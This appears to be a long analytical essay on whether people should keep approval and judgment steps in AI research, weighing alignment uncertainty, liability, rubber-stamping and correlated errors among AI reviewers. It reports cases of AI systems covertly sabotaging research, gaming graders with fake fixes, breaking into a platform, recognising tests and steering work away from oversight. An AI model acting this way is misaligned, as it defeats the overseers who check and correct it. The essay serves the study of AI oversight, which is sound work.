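Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to disclose any case where an agent made a decision reserved for humans, and to plant flaws in some proposals to test whether approvers notice them. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how AI is used in high-stakes decisions, and consider this one of the more feasible measures for companies to start with.

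### One gate or several

A person who approves a finished model sees a summary of it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, one on whether a model's capabilities have crossed a risk threshold and one on whether the safeguards work. Both are useful, but neither is likely to mention a detail such as a bonus for short bug fixes. By the time anyone writes these reports, thousands of small changes to code, data and graders may have gone into the model. The company has also paid for the training, so rejecting the model would be expensive. On this view, final human approval is mostly a formality, because the decisions that shaped the model came earlier and nobody treated them as important.

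One reply is to require human approval before any step that could be undone only by repeating expensive training. The new grader would need approval before it is used in the main run, but not before it is merged into the codebase, since an engineer can remove it the next day. The four routes suggest that approval should also come before a dataset joins the main pre-training mix, before a checkpoint becomes the basis for a new model, and before a new evaluation replaces the one people use to choose between models. A company might face a few dozen of these decisions for each model, few enough for people to spend days on each.

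Some policies and proposals now address model development. OpenAI's proposed documentation for reinforcement learning runs would apply in the middle of training. The company's 2025 framework already required safeguards during development once a model reached the "Critical" level of capability, whatever the plans for release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also sees a need to examine risks earlier, and warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they now emerge during development itself.

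Earlier gates help more with the number of decisions than with the reliance on summaries. The person deciding on the grader will still start from the agent's report, which showed a gain at every size. The approver found the fakes only by reading the fixes. A gate is therefore of little use unless the approver has the underlying material and time to read some of it.

Small changes can also add up without any one of them looking important. If each of 20 successive changes makes a model explain 1% less of its actions, the total loss is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, but no approver sees a loss of more than 1%. Comparing each new model with both its predecessor and a model from several generations back would make this drift easier to spot.

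A company may also pass a point of no return without recognising it. According to IT之家, Anthropic told investors that it had once noticed a large acceleration in its own research only afterwards, and that this could happen again. Fixed human review points, such as one before every main training run, apply even if nobody notices that the pace has changed.

Companies can also make more of their decisions reversible. If they keep old checkpoints and raw data, and record which model wrote, filtered or graded what, they can trace a fault to its source and retrain only the models it affected. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work. Better records would reduce the number of decisions that people have to get right the first time, but retraining would still be expensive, so the largest runs would remain hard to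 undo.

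## The case for keeping people in the judgment steps

Some researchers want people to keep deciding what goes into a large training run, however capable AI becomes, because such a run is so hard to undo. A strict version of this demand comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin began in 2023. Participants at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing agreed on red lines for AI development. The first red line in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bars AI systems from copying or improving themselves, or creating new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance".

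Requiring only approval would let a company have agents do all the research and a person sign at the end, while also requiring assistance implies that people take some part in the work. The signatories, who include Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, also said that developers should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Venice later in 2024, added that developers must show this to their national authorities.

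The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), from a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts, calls for less. It says nobody should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". A company with good monitoring and an off switch could meet that condition without any human judgment steps.

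The Beijing signatories gave only a general reason for their red line, which was that the risk of losing control could grow greatly as AI approaches or passes human intelligence. Other writers supply the parts of a more detailed argument:

1. Nobody can yet show that a capable AI has the aims its makers intended.
2. A bad choice of research direction is harder to spot than a bad line of code.
3. People who make the choices learn what the company is building, and people who only receive reports do not.
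4. Decisions with such large effects need someone who can answer for them.
5. A company that drops a human step will find it hard to restore.

If all five are true, companies have good reason to keep people making some research decisions, even ones that AI might make just as well.

### Aims that nobody can verify

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts the first premise. *An Alien Mind* distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do the task it has been given) from value alignment (whether it sticks to good principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar). A company can test goal alignment by setting tasks, but value alignment is harder to test because it concerns situations nobody has tried yet. Predicting a model's behavior in them would take a theory of how its training carries over to new cases, and Pachocki writes that "we do not have a satisfactory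 theory of generalization".

The two main methods of training models to behave well have known weaknesses. One rewards a model for following written principles, which works well on average but depends on whether training covered similar situations. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they respected a limit on manipulating people but ignored limits they had learned in other settings. The other method relies on examples of good behaviour in the text a model first learns from, but later training on very hard tasks can teach the model to bend its principles to reach the goal.

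OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read the reasoning that models write down as they work. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at controlling what they write.

Simulations also suggest that some models would act on aims of their own. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which models covertly undermined AI research they objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 of 20 runs, and another model did it once in 20. Ten others never did it in 200 runs, although all ten sometimes interfered without permission but told the team. The researchers adjusted the scenario to bring out failures, so these figures show that covert sabotage is possible but not how common it would be inside a company. Gemini also remarked in 12 of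 its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

Some researchers think alignment is going better than this suggests. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned over six months of 2025, by the best measure the company had. Fairly simple changes to training brought one group of serious failures close to zero. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

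A better-aligned model may still not be safe enough for the work it is given. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) argues that alignment has improved along with capability, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if agents make one harmful decision in every 1,000 and a company lets them make 10,000 decisions, 10 will be harmful. If the rate falls to one in 10,000 but the company now lets them make a million decisions, 100 will be harmful.

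Fixing known failures also does not fix unknown ones. Anthropic had already reported substantial progress on the failures in an earlier set of tests when Lynch and colleagues found theirs. Leike, who is optimistic, describes current alignment work as "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. His evidence gives good reason to expect that the first premise could one day be false, but he doesn't claim that it already is.

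### Bad directions that look like good research

Bad research directions can be harder to notice than bad code, which often makes a program fail, because they can lead to careful, accurate studies of the wrong thing. Pistillo and colleagues give examples of what a misaligned agent could do if it set a company's research priorities. It could favour designs that make future models hard to monitor, approve safety experiments that waste resources, or use computing power to improve its own hacking skills. A reviewer who read any one of the resulting reports might find nothing wrong with it, because the fault would be in the choice of which studies to run.

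The AISI paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why even an honest agent could go wrong here. It calls a task crisp if experts can check the answer and reliably agree on it, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if there is no clear standard. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus, but others are hard because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Steering a body of research is one of the hard ones, since it means judging whether each direction is worthwhile and whether the directions together cover enough ground.

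Training can make errors on such tasks harder to find. If people reward work that looks right to them, training removes only the errors they notice. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden motives and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can tell what the test is for.

The choice of direction also determines how much a set of results can be trusted as a whole. Suppose five safety studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. An agent that chose the five studies would also have determined what they had in common, and someone checking them one at a time could easily miss a shared assumption.

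Faults inside a single research project are hard to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers fully identified planted faults in safety research only 17% of the time, and that the best AI reviewers probably did better. They didn't test the choice of research question, so their result doesn't show that bad research directions are harder to catch than other faults.

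Leike expects that people can follow the work of an AI researcher about as good as they are, since AI research is their own field. He also thinks companies can often turn fuzzy work into something measurable by writing a scoring rubric and refining it until it is hard to cheat. But he admits his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 and doesn't really know why. He adds that decisions calling for taste take up a very small part of the time spent on alignment research. If so, leaving those decisions to people would use little of their time, though agents might still have to wait for the answers.

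A more awkward objection is that people choose bad directions too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. If bad directions are hard to spot, so are the ones people choose, which seems to be a reason to leave the choice to whoever makes it best, whether human or AI.

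Bowkis and colleagues reply that science usually recovers from bad choices because later experiments expose them. Alignment research may not be able to recover this way, because a company that wrongly concludes a model is safe could deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. Copies of one model are also more likely than a group of people to make the same mistake. This is a good argument for having several independent judges, but some of them could be AI models from other companies. The case for human judges in particular depends on the worry that an AI judge might have a hidden goal. Human researchers may choose badly, but they are unlikely to be steering the work towards such a goal.

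### Learning by choosing

A research lead who picks five ideas out of thirty has to compare them, and afterwards knows what the other 25 were and why they were rejected. Someone who only reads about the five results learns much less. In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, an essay about science in general, Tan (2025) compares automating this kind of thinking to taking a forklift to the gym, which lifts the weights without making anyone stronger. Tan is happy for automation to supply more ideas and experiments if people still do the choosing and evaluating.

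Pistillo and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI companies. When agents only carry out tasks, staff may not know exactly how an agent reached a goal, but they know what the goal was. Once agents set priorities, staff may also lose track of which goals the research serves and why.

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI model of that name, provides some evidence from a real project. Participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. In 76% of them, a person got the work moving again, mostly by supplying missing context, diagnosing the problem or changing the method. The researcher took the lesson into the next task, while what the agent learned stayed in that session or its records. This fits the premise that researchers learn from being involved, but the project had no comparison group of people who only read reports, so it can't show how much they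 gained.

A good explanation might teach people more than taking part in a project would. An AI that knew the project thoroughly could answer any question about it and go through every option it had rejected. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) partly concedes this. It calls for better explanations, but points out that people rarely study them closely, that they can be wrong, and that seeing a recommendation first makes people more likely to agree with it. It also cites studies, mostly from outside AI research, in which people who relied on AI did less of the critical thinking needed to judge an explanation.

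This reply also weakens the case for some human steps. If reading explanations is a poor way to learn, people won't learn much by reading an agent's report and approving its recommendation. In the Atria Dawn project, people made 85.5% of the final choices about methods and settings, but in over half of all those choices, a person picked an option that AI had proposed. The team worries that people could end up as "reviewers who can only say 'yes'". Agents proposed only 16.9% of the goals, however. The premise is therefore a good reason for people to keep proposing and comparing options, but a weak reason to keep requiring their approval at the end.

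### Someone to answer for the decision

When a company releases a powerful model, or starts training a much stronger one, it takes a risk on behalf of people who had no say. The fourth premise is that somebody should have to answer for this, by giving their reasons, taking the blame if the reasons were bad and facing consequences such as dismissal or prosecution. An AI system can give reasons, but nobody can sue it or send it to prison. Tan thinks AI could not take responsibility for such choices even if it became good at making them.

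The choices also depend on values. Suppose a new model would speed up the search for medicines but carry a small risk of disaster, and a company could reduce the risk by waiting six months. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to wait. More intelligence might improve their estimates, but it wouldn't settle how many lives saved would justify the risk.

Responsibility can shift to agents without anyone deciding that it should. Many researchers on the Atria Dawn project used modes that let agents act without asking permission, so that long runs would not stall. According to the team, "convenience, rather than any deliberate allocation of authority" set the limits on what agents could do. The team wants clear rules on who accepts the risks and who remains accountable.

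But a company can be liable for a decision that no person made. A carmaker is liable for faulty brakes whether or not an engineer approved them. Similarly, the Rome Declaration would make developers liable if their models broke the developers' published principles. Liability may work better than human approval, since it encourages a company to use whichever decision-maker makes the fewest mistakes. It also avoids blaming an employee for signing something that nobody could have checked.

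Liability works less well for the largest harms. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. A payment afterwards also can't settle whether the company should have taken the risk.

The objection still narrows the premise considerably. Liability is probably enough for ordinary research decisions, such as which web-page filter to test. Human decisions are harder to replace where outsiders could suffer serious harm. Even then, a company executive may be the wrong person to decide. If the public bears the risk, a public authority has a better claim to decide whether to take it. The Venice statement gives national authorities part of this role by requiring developers to satisfy them.

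### Steps that are hard to restore

A company can remove a review step in an afternoon, but restoring it takes people who can do the job. Those people may have left, and the remaining staff may never have learned it. Mitchell and colleagues base their version of this argument on the "irony of automation", which Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operators lose their skills and their sense of what is going on, which makes them less able to step in when they are most needed.

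Research taste takes a long time to acquire and may be especially easy to lose. Researchers learn to choose large projects partly by choosing small ones, so if agents make all the small choices, a company may in a few years have nobody ready to make the large ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never develop its basic skills.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how habitual approval could affect the agents, though they have not measured this effect. Tired reviewers approve plans quickly, especially plans that read well. If the company counts each approval as a success and trains on it, the next agents may learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those plans would make careful review harder if the company later wanted it again.

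One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works through a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as AI is changing.

A company could also preserve its researchers' skill at judging research through practice, without leaving real decisions to them. Tan suggests that students can practise research skills separately from professional work, and a company might have its researchers practise on old projects whose results it already knows. But people who practised only on old projects would not know the current ones well enough to take over at short notice, and the company would still have to rearrange its work around their decisions.

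Keeping a judgment step doesn't guarantee that people keep the skill it requires. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which applies to people who spend all day approving agents' plans. To stay capable of taking over from the agents, researchers probably have to do some of the choosing and interpreting themselves.

### Temporary and lasting reasons

The arguments about unverified aims and bad directions are reasons to wait, and they would be much weaker if a developer could show that an AI had the intended aims and chose research well. The Beijing signatories suggest that evidence such as rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs might show that a system will not cross a red line, and similar evidence could be used here. But Pachocki thinks a satisfactory theory of generalization is unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful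 AI. With that help, people would be relying on AI for the evidence that AI is trustworthy. A proof might also cover only one model, in which case the reasons for caution would apply again to the next one.

Accountability would matter even if AI could be trusted perfectly to do what people wanted. When people disagreed about what they wanted, someone would still have to settle the disagreement and answer to those who lost out.

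The argument about learning would weaken if AI stopped making serious mistakes, because people would have less need to understand research well enough to catch them. They would still need to understand it to know what to ask for. The Atria Dawn team points out that people's requests are limited by their own knowledge. That limit would apply equally to requests to a trustworthy AI. The difficulty of restoring a step matters only if someone may want it back, so it adds to the other reasons for keeping people involved and holds only as long as they do.

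Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reject any time limit on human oversight because some of their twelve arguments for it have no time limit. They group the arguments by type of risk, not by how long each will last. Several concern faults in AI systems that engineers might fix, such as cheating to get a high score, hiding steps of reasoning or being open to attack. Another concerns ethical dilemmas on which people disagree, which better engineering wouldn't resolve. Their refusal to set a limit is therefore more convincing for the dilemmas than for the faults.

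Mitchell and colleagues argue that a perfect agent is unrealistic, because a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them. If they are right, people will always have some reason to check agents' decisions, though perhaps not every kind of decision.

The temporary reasons justify keeping people in many steps for now, including choosing experiments, interpreting results and approving new training data. A company that relies on these reasons should be able to say what evidence would change its mind. The lasting reasons cover fewer decisions, mainly what the research is for and which risks to impose on other people. The Beijing red line has no end date, so even an AI whose aims everyone could verify would need human approval and assistance to build its successor. Accountability could justify requiring approval indefinitely, but requiring assistance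 for that long is harder to justify unless people have to take part in the research to understand what they could ask for.

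## The case that human judgment steps become useless or harmful

Most arguments for keeping people in research decisions assume that those people will judge well, or at least notice some things that AI misses. Critics doubt this. They argue that a person who overrules a better judge makes decisions worse, and that a check that no longer works makes everyone else less careful. They add that waiting for people delays safety research as well as research that makes AI more capable, and that the people in charge may be biased, careless or seeking power. Most of these critics are writing about something other than AI companies, and few of them want to remove every human step.

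### Overruling a better judge

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, comes closest to making the first argument about AI research. He spent months tuning the training setup for GPT-2, an older language model, and then let an agent work on it for one night. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found adjustments he had overlooked. He advised researchers to stop being the bottleneck, and he thinks those at the big labs trust their intuition too much. Fortune (2026) quotes his prediction that all the leading labs will have swarms of agents test ideas on small models and move the best ones to larger scales, while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges".

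Karpathy limits his advice to work that has an objective measure of success, and says models are still worse at anything "softer". Most human judgment steps have no such measure, so his advice doesn't apply to them. Nobody prominent in AI research seems to argue that people should also give up the choices no metric can settle.

Experiments in other fields give some support to the case that human judgment steps become useless or harmful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people, an AI and the two together on the same task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone.

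That average combines gains and losses, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. One team found both patterns with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the AI.

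In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as a research lead does with an agent's proposal. If the pattern carries over to AI research, a human veto that improves decisions today could make them worse once AI becomes the better judge, even if people are just as careful.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect. But the loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a 420-paper review of generative AI by Vaccaro's team. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures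 may be wrong.

These results are harder to apply to an AI company. The experimenters could score every answer, so they knew whether the person or the AI was better. Nobody has an answer key for which of thirty research ideas deserves computing time. A company might therefore drop its human veto because AI seems to have better judgment, when it is only more persuasive.

The finding that Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents has a different weakness. A bug that an engineer catches never causes an incident, so the sample contained only bugs that engineers had missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers caught 900 bugs out of 1,000 and that the AI would have caught 33 of the 100 they missed. If the AI would have caught 880 of the other 900, it is the better reviewer. If it would have caught only 500 of them, replacing the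 engineers with the AI would let through 467 bugs instead of 100. In both cases, using engineers and AI together would let through only 67.

The finding is therefore a good reason to add an AI reviewer, but not to remove the human one. When Anthropic compared Claude's choices of research steps with its researchers', it avoided such a sample by also testing moments when the researcher had chosen well.

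### What a human veto costs and saves

In an example with invented numbers, agents submit 1,000 research proposals. An AI deciding alone makes the wrong call on 20% of them, while a person with the last word makes the wrong call on 30%. If each wrong call wastes a day of computing, the AI's errors waste 200 days and the person's waste 300, so the company should apparently let the AI decide alone.

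Suppose 2 of the 1,000 proposals contain a hidden, serious harm, such as a change to training that would teach the next model to conceal its mistakes. Each counts as a loss of 200 if it goes ahead. The AI lets both through, and the person catches one.

| Who decides | Ordinary errors | Hidden harms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Person with the last word | 300 | 200 | 500 |
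| Person who approves whatever the AI recommends | 200 | 400 | 600, plus the cost of delay |

The person makes 100 more ordinary errors than the AI and still saves the company 100 units. Anyone who compared only their accuracy would have chosen the AI. For each proposal, the human step pays if

A human judgment step does more good than harm when (chance of a hidden harm) × (share the person catches) × (severity of the harm) > (added harm from ordinary errors) + (harm from delay).

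In the illustration, the left side is 0.002 × 0.5 × 200 = 0.2, and the added errors cause a loss of 0.1, so the step is worth keeping as long as the loss from delay is less than 0.1 per proposal. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly allow that people may still be worth including where rare errors cause very large losses, provided that they prevent some of those errors.

Even if there is no delay, the person has to catch at least a quarter of the hidden harms to make up for the added errors. Human reviewers caught 17% in Shenoy and colleagues' study of sabotaged research. At that rate, the person's total in the illustration would be 632, and the company would do better with the AI alone.

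The chance of a hidden harm is also difficult to estimate. If 2 in 1,000 proposals contain one, a batch of 1,000 will have none about 14% of the time, so even a reviewer who inspected a batch perfectly could wrongly conclude that the danger is negligible. People who want to drop the step can reasonably expect hidden harms to become rarer as AI improves, but those who want to keep it can just as reasonably expect each harm to be more severe, because more capable models can do more damage.

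Rubber-stamping reduces the share caught to zero, which makes the left side of the condition zero. The added errors also fall to zero, because the person agrees with the AI on everything, but the delay remains. The company would then be better off without the human step.

A better AI may make people more likely to rubber-stamp its work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In another experiment it describes, radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. More experienced radiologists were misled less, but they were still misled. If approvers in AI companies behave similarly, they could catch a smaller share of mistakes just as the harm from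 those mistakes grows.

A narrower veto might work better than either option. If the person refused only proposals that looked dangerous, left judgments of ordinary quality to the AI and raised no false alarms, the total in the illustration would be 200 + 200 = 400. *AutoAnalysis* provides some experimental support for dividing the work this way. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the comparison can't show that the division caused the improvement. The research on human vetoes is therefore mainly evidence against letting people overrule AI on everything.

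### False assurance

An approver who signs everything can make hidden harms more likely, because other people may rely on the signature. An engineer may skip a test because a research lead will look at the change anyway, and a board may give agents wider permissions because a person approves what they do. If everybody knew that the approver signed everything, the step would do little harm beyond the delay.

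Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the damage the algorithms cause.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the green labels that companies put on polluting products. One of its examples shows how adding a person can remove a protection. European data protection law gives people certain rights, including a right to an explanation, only over decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation that has an employee sign each decision may therefore no longer owe anyone an explanation. Rules for AI companies could create the same loophole if they required strong safety evidence only for decisions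 that AI makes alone. A company could then avoid producing that evidence by having someone sign each decision.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, goes further and calls human review of general-purpose AI incoherent. When the AI does the analysis, a reviewer can verify it only by doing the analysis again, which uses up the time the AI was meant to save. This claim is too strong for some AI research. The approver of the bug-fixing grader, for example, could find fake fixes by reading a sample of 50 fixes, without retraining the model. The objection is stronger when the AI judges whether a line of research is worth pursuing, because checking that judgment means comparing most of the alternatives again.

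These critics mainly object to checks that exist in name only. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls these "fictional human oversight" and recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge for themselves. Green wants agencies to show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and then get democratic approval, before they use an algorithm. An AI company that followed this advice would test its approval steps, keep those that passed, and drop or redesign the rest. It would probably have to plant flaws for reviewers to find, since real hidden harms may be too rare to show whether reviewers catch them.

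### Slower safety research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the argument about delay in an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. Carlsmith argues that a company is in danger once it has built AI more capable than any it knows how to make safe. If agents speed up capability research while safety research waits for people, capability will pull ahead unless the company holds it back very firmly.

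Keeping human steps everywhere could slow safety research more than capability research, if safety research involves more judgment. As another illustration, take two projects that each need 20 days of work. The capability project involves 18 days of coding and experiments and 2 days of human judgment, while the safety project involves 10 days of each. Agents then make the coding and experiments ten times as fast:

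capability project: 18/10 + 2 = 3.8 days

safety project: 10/10 + 10 = 11 days

The two projects used to take equally long, but now the safety project takes almost three times as long. Anthropic has already run into this kind of bottleneck in its engineering, where people can't review code as fast as agents write it.

Agents can also do some safety research well. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents had found ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, and that their best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. But the agents could measure their progress with benchmarks, so this is stronger evidence for letting agents do measurable safety work than for letting them choose what to measure.

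The main objections to dropping human steps are that safety research may not speed up much without them and that capability research may speed up sooner. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes the assumption that alignment research will become more productive in step with AI's capabilities. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and depend more on engineering. The forecast is rough, based on about a week's thought. If it is right, dropping human steps everywhere would widen the gap between capability and safety research that worries Carlsmith.

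The other objection is that the delay may be small. Leike estimates that decisions calling for taste take up very little of the time in alignment research. If he is right, most of the difference between the two projects would disappear. If the safety project needed only 1 day of judgment and 19 days of other work, agents would cut the total to 2.9 days, and the human step would be worth the delay even if it caught errors only occasionally.

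Carlsmith proposes as a milestone AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and he says people might still want to check its work even then. His argument is therefore a strong reason to let agents do safety research, but a much weaker reason to let them approve it.

### The people who hold the veto

The safety of keeping people in charge depends on who those people are. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, by Tom Davidson, tentatively concludes that a person or small group using AI to seize power would be worse than AI seizing power itself. Evolution and everyday life have often rewarded people for selfishness, while developers train AI to be helpful and honest and can monitor it more closely than people. Someone who seizes power is also likely to be worse than the average person, and may be vengeful or sadistic.

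Davidson gives several reasons for doubt. If an AI seized power, its training would have at least partly failed, and an AI's values are harder to predict than a person's. Future models may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting results, rather than from training that rewards kindness.

The essay is about takeovers and does not propose removing people from research decisions. No prominent writer seems to have taken the argument that far, but it is relevant to those decisions too. A research lead with sole control of the training data could add examples that make later models secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, and an honest AI with the power to refuse might prevent this.

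Ordinary bias is much more common than plots of this kind. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and the number they rolled affected their decision. In another experiment, researchers altered listing prices, which influenced experienced estate agents as much as students, but the agents mostly denied it. Senior AI researchers may be just as sure that their choices rest on the evidence. Requarth notes that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether it shifts their thinking.

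Human approvers also give outsiders someone to attack. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) warns that oversight can increase risk in this way if nobody protects the overseers. A foreign government that failed to break into a company's computers might be able to bribe or threaten the person who approves the company's training runs.

But removing the approvers would leave executives in power. They would still tell the agents what to work on, and would no longer need the cooperation of hundreds of researchers, some of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. An executive can train a secret loyalty into a model more easily if they only have to instruct agents than if they have to get the data past a dozen colleagues. The argument is therefore a better reason to share the veto among people with different interests, and have AI check them too, than to abolish it.

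### Independent errors

The main reply to the case against human vetoes is that a check is valuable because it is independent of what it checks, and average accuracy does not measure independence. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 95% of all faults but misses the same 5% that the agents writing the proposals miss in their own work. That reviewer adds nothing to the agents' own checking. A person who catches only half of all faults, but whose misses are unrelated to the agents', will find about half of the faults the agents miss.

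Bowkis and colleagues point out that people are not fully independent of AI either, because training AI on human approval leaves the errors that people tend to miss.

Supporters of dropping the human step can answer that other AI systems could provide independent review. A company could have models from three developers review every proposal, at any hour and in far greater detail than a person could. But it is unclear whether models from different developers make different mistakes.

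Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this by having AI judges choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they always coincided. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation:

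*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three judges therefore provided little more independent evidence than one.

Other studies have also found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. The most capable models, which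 a company would most want as reviewers, may therefore be the least independent of each other.

Adding weaker models may make a group of AI judges more independent. On the main test that Hossain and colleagues used, the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved together. On a second test, about safety, the mixed group was the most accurate. A company could therefore get some independence by using AI judges, though it might have to accept slightly worse ordinary judgments, as it does with a human veto.

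Hossain and colleagues compared AI judges only with each other, and on pairs of answers rather than research proposals. People learn from different experiences than models do, so a model's errors may well be less similar to a person's than to another model's. The size of that difference is unclear for the decisions an AI company has to make.

In the earlier illustration, the answer would determine whether the human veto was worth keeping. If a group of AI reviewers caught 80% of the hidden harms, the expected loss from the rest would be 80. A person who caught half of those would prevent a loss of 40 but add 100 through ordinary errors, so the company should drop the veto. If the reviewers shared the first AI's blind spots and caught only 10%, the same person would prevent a loss of 180 and still add only 100, so the company should keep it.

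## The case for handing over judgment in stages

The value of a human veto varies with the kind of decision and changes with each new model. Supporters of a staged handover, or "earned autonomy", therefore want AI to earn authority over each kind of decision separately, with more proof required where a mistake would do more harm.

Experts from 13 countries who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research support a general version of the idea. Their guidance on AI agents lets an organisation relax its approval requirements as an agent shows it performs well, depending on how risky an action is and how easily someone could reverse it. An AI company following this guidance would still have to define good performance at choosing research, which is much harder than defining good performance at booking flights.

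### When AI would be safer than human oversight

*How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (Clymer, 2025) considers what evidence would justify relying on AI agents to develop AI safely with little help from people. Under its test, a company should hand over a task if agents would do it more safely than the people they replace, even if some danger remains. Human overseers can also leak secrets, poison training data or make mistakes, so keeping them is not necessarily safer.

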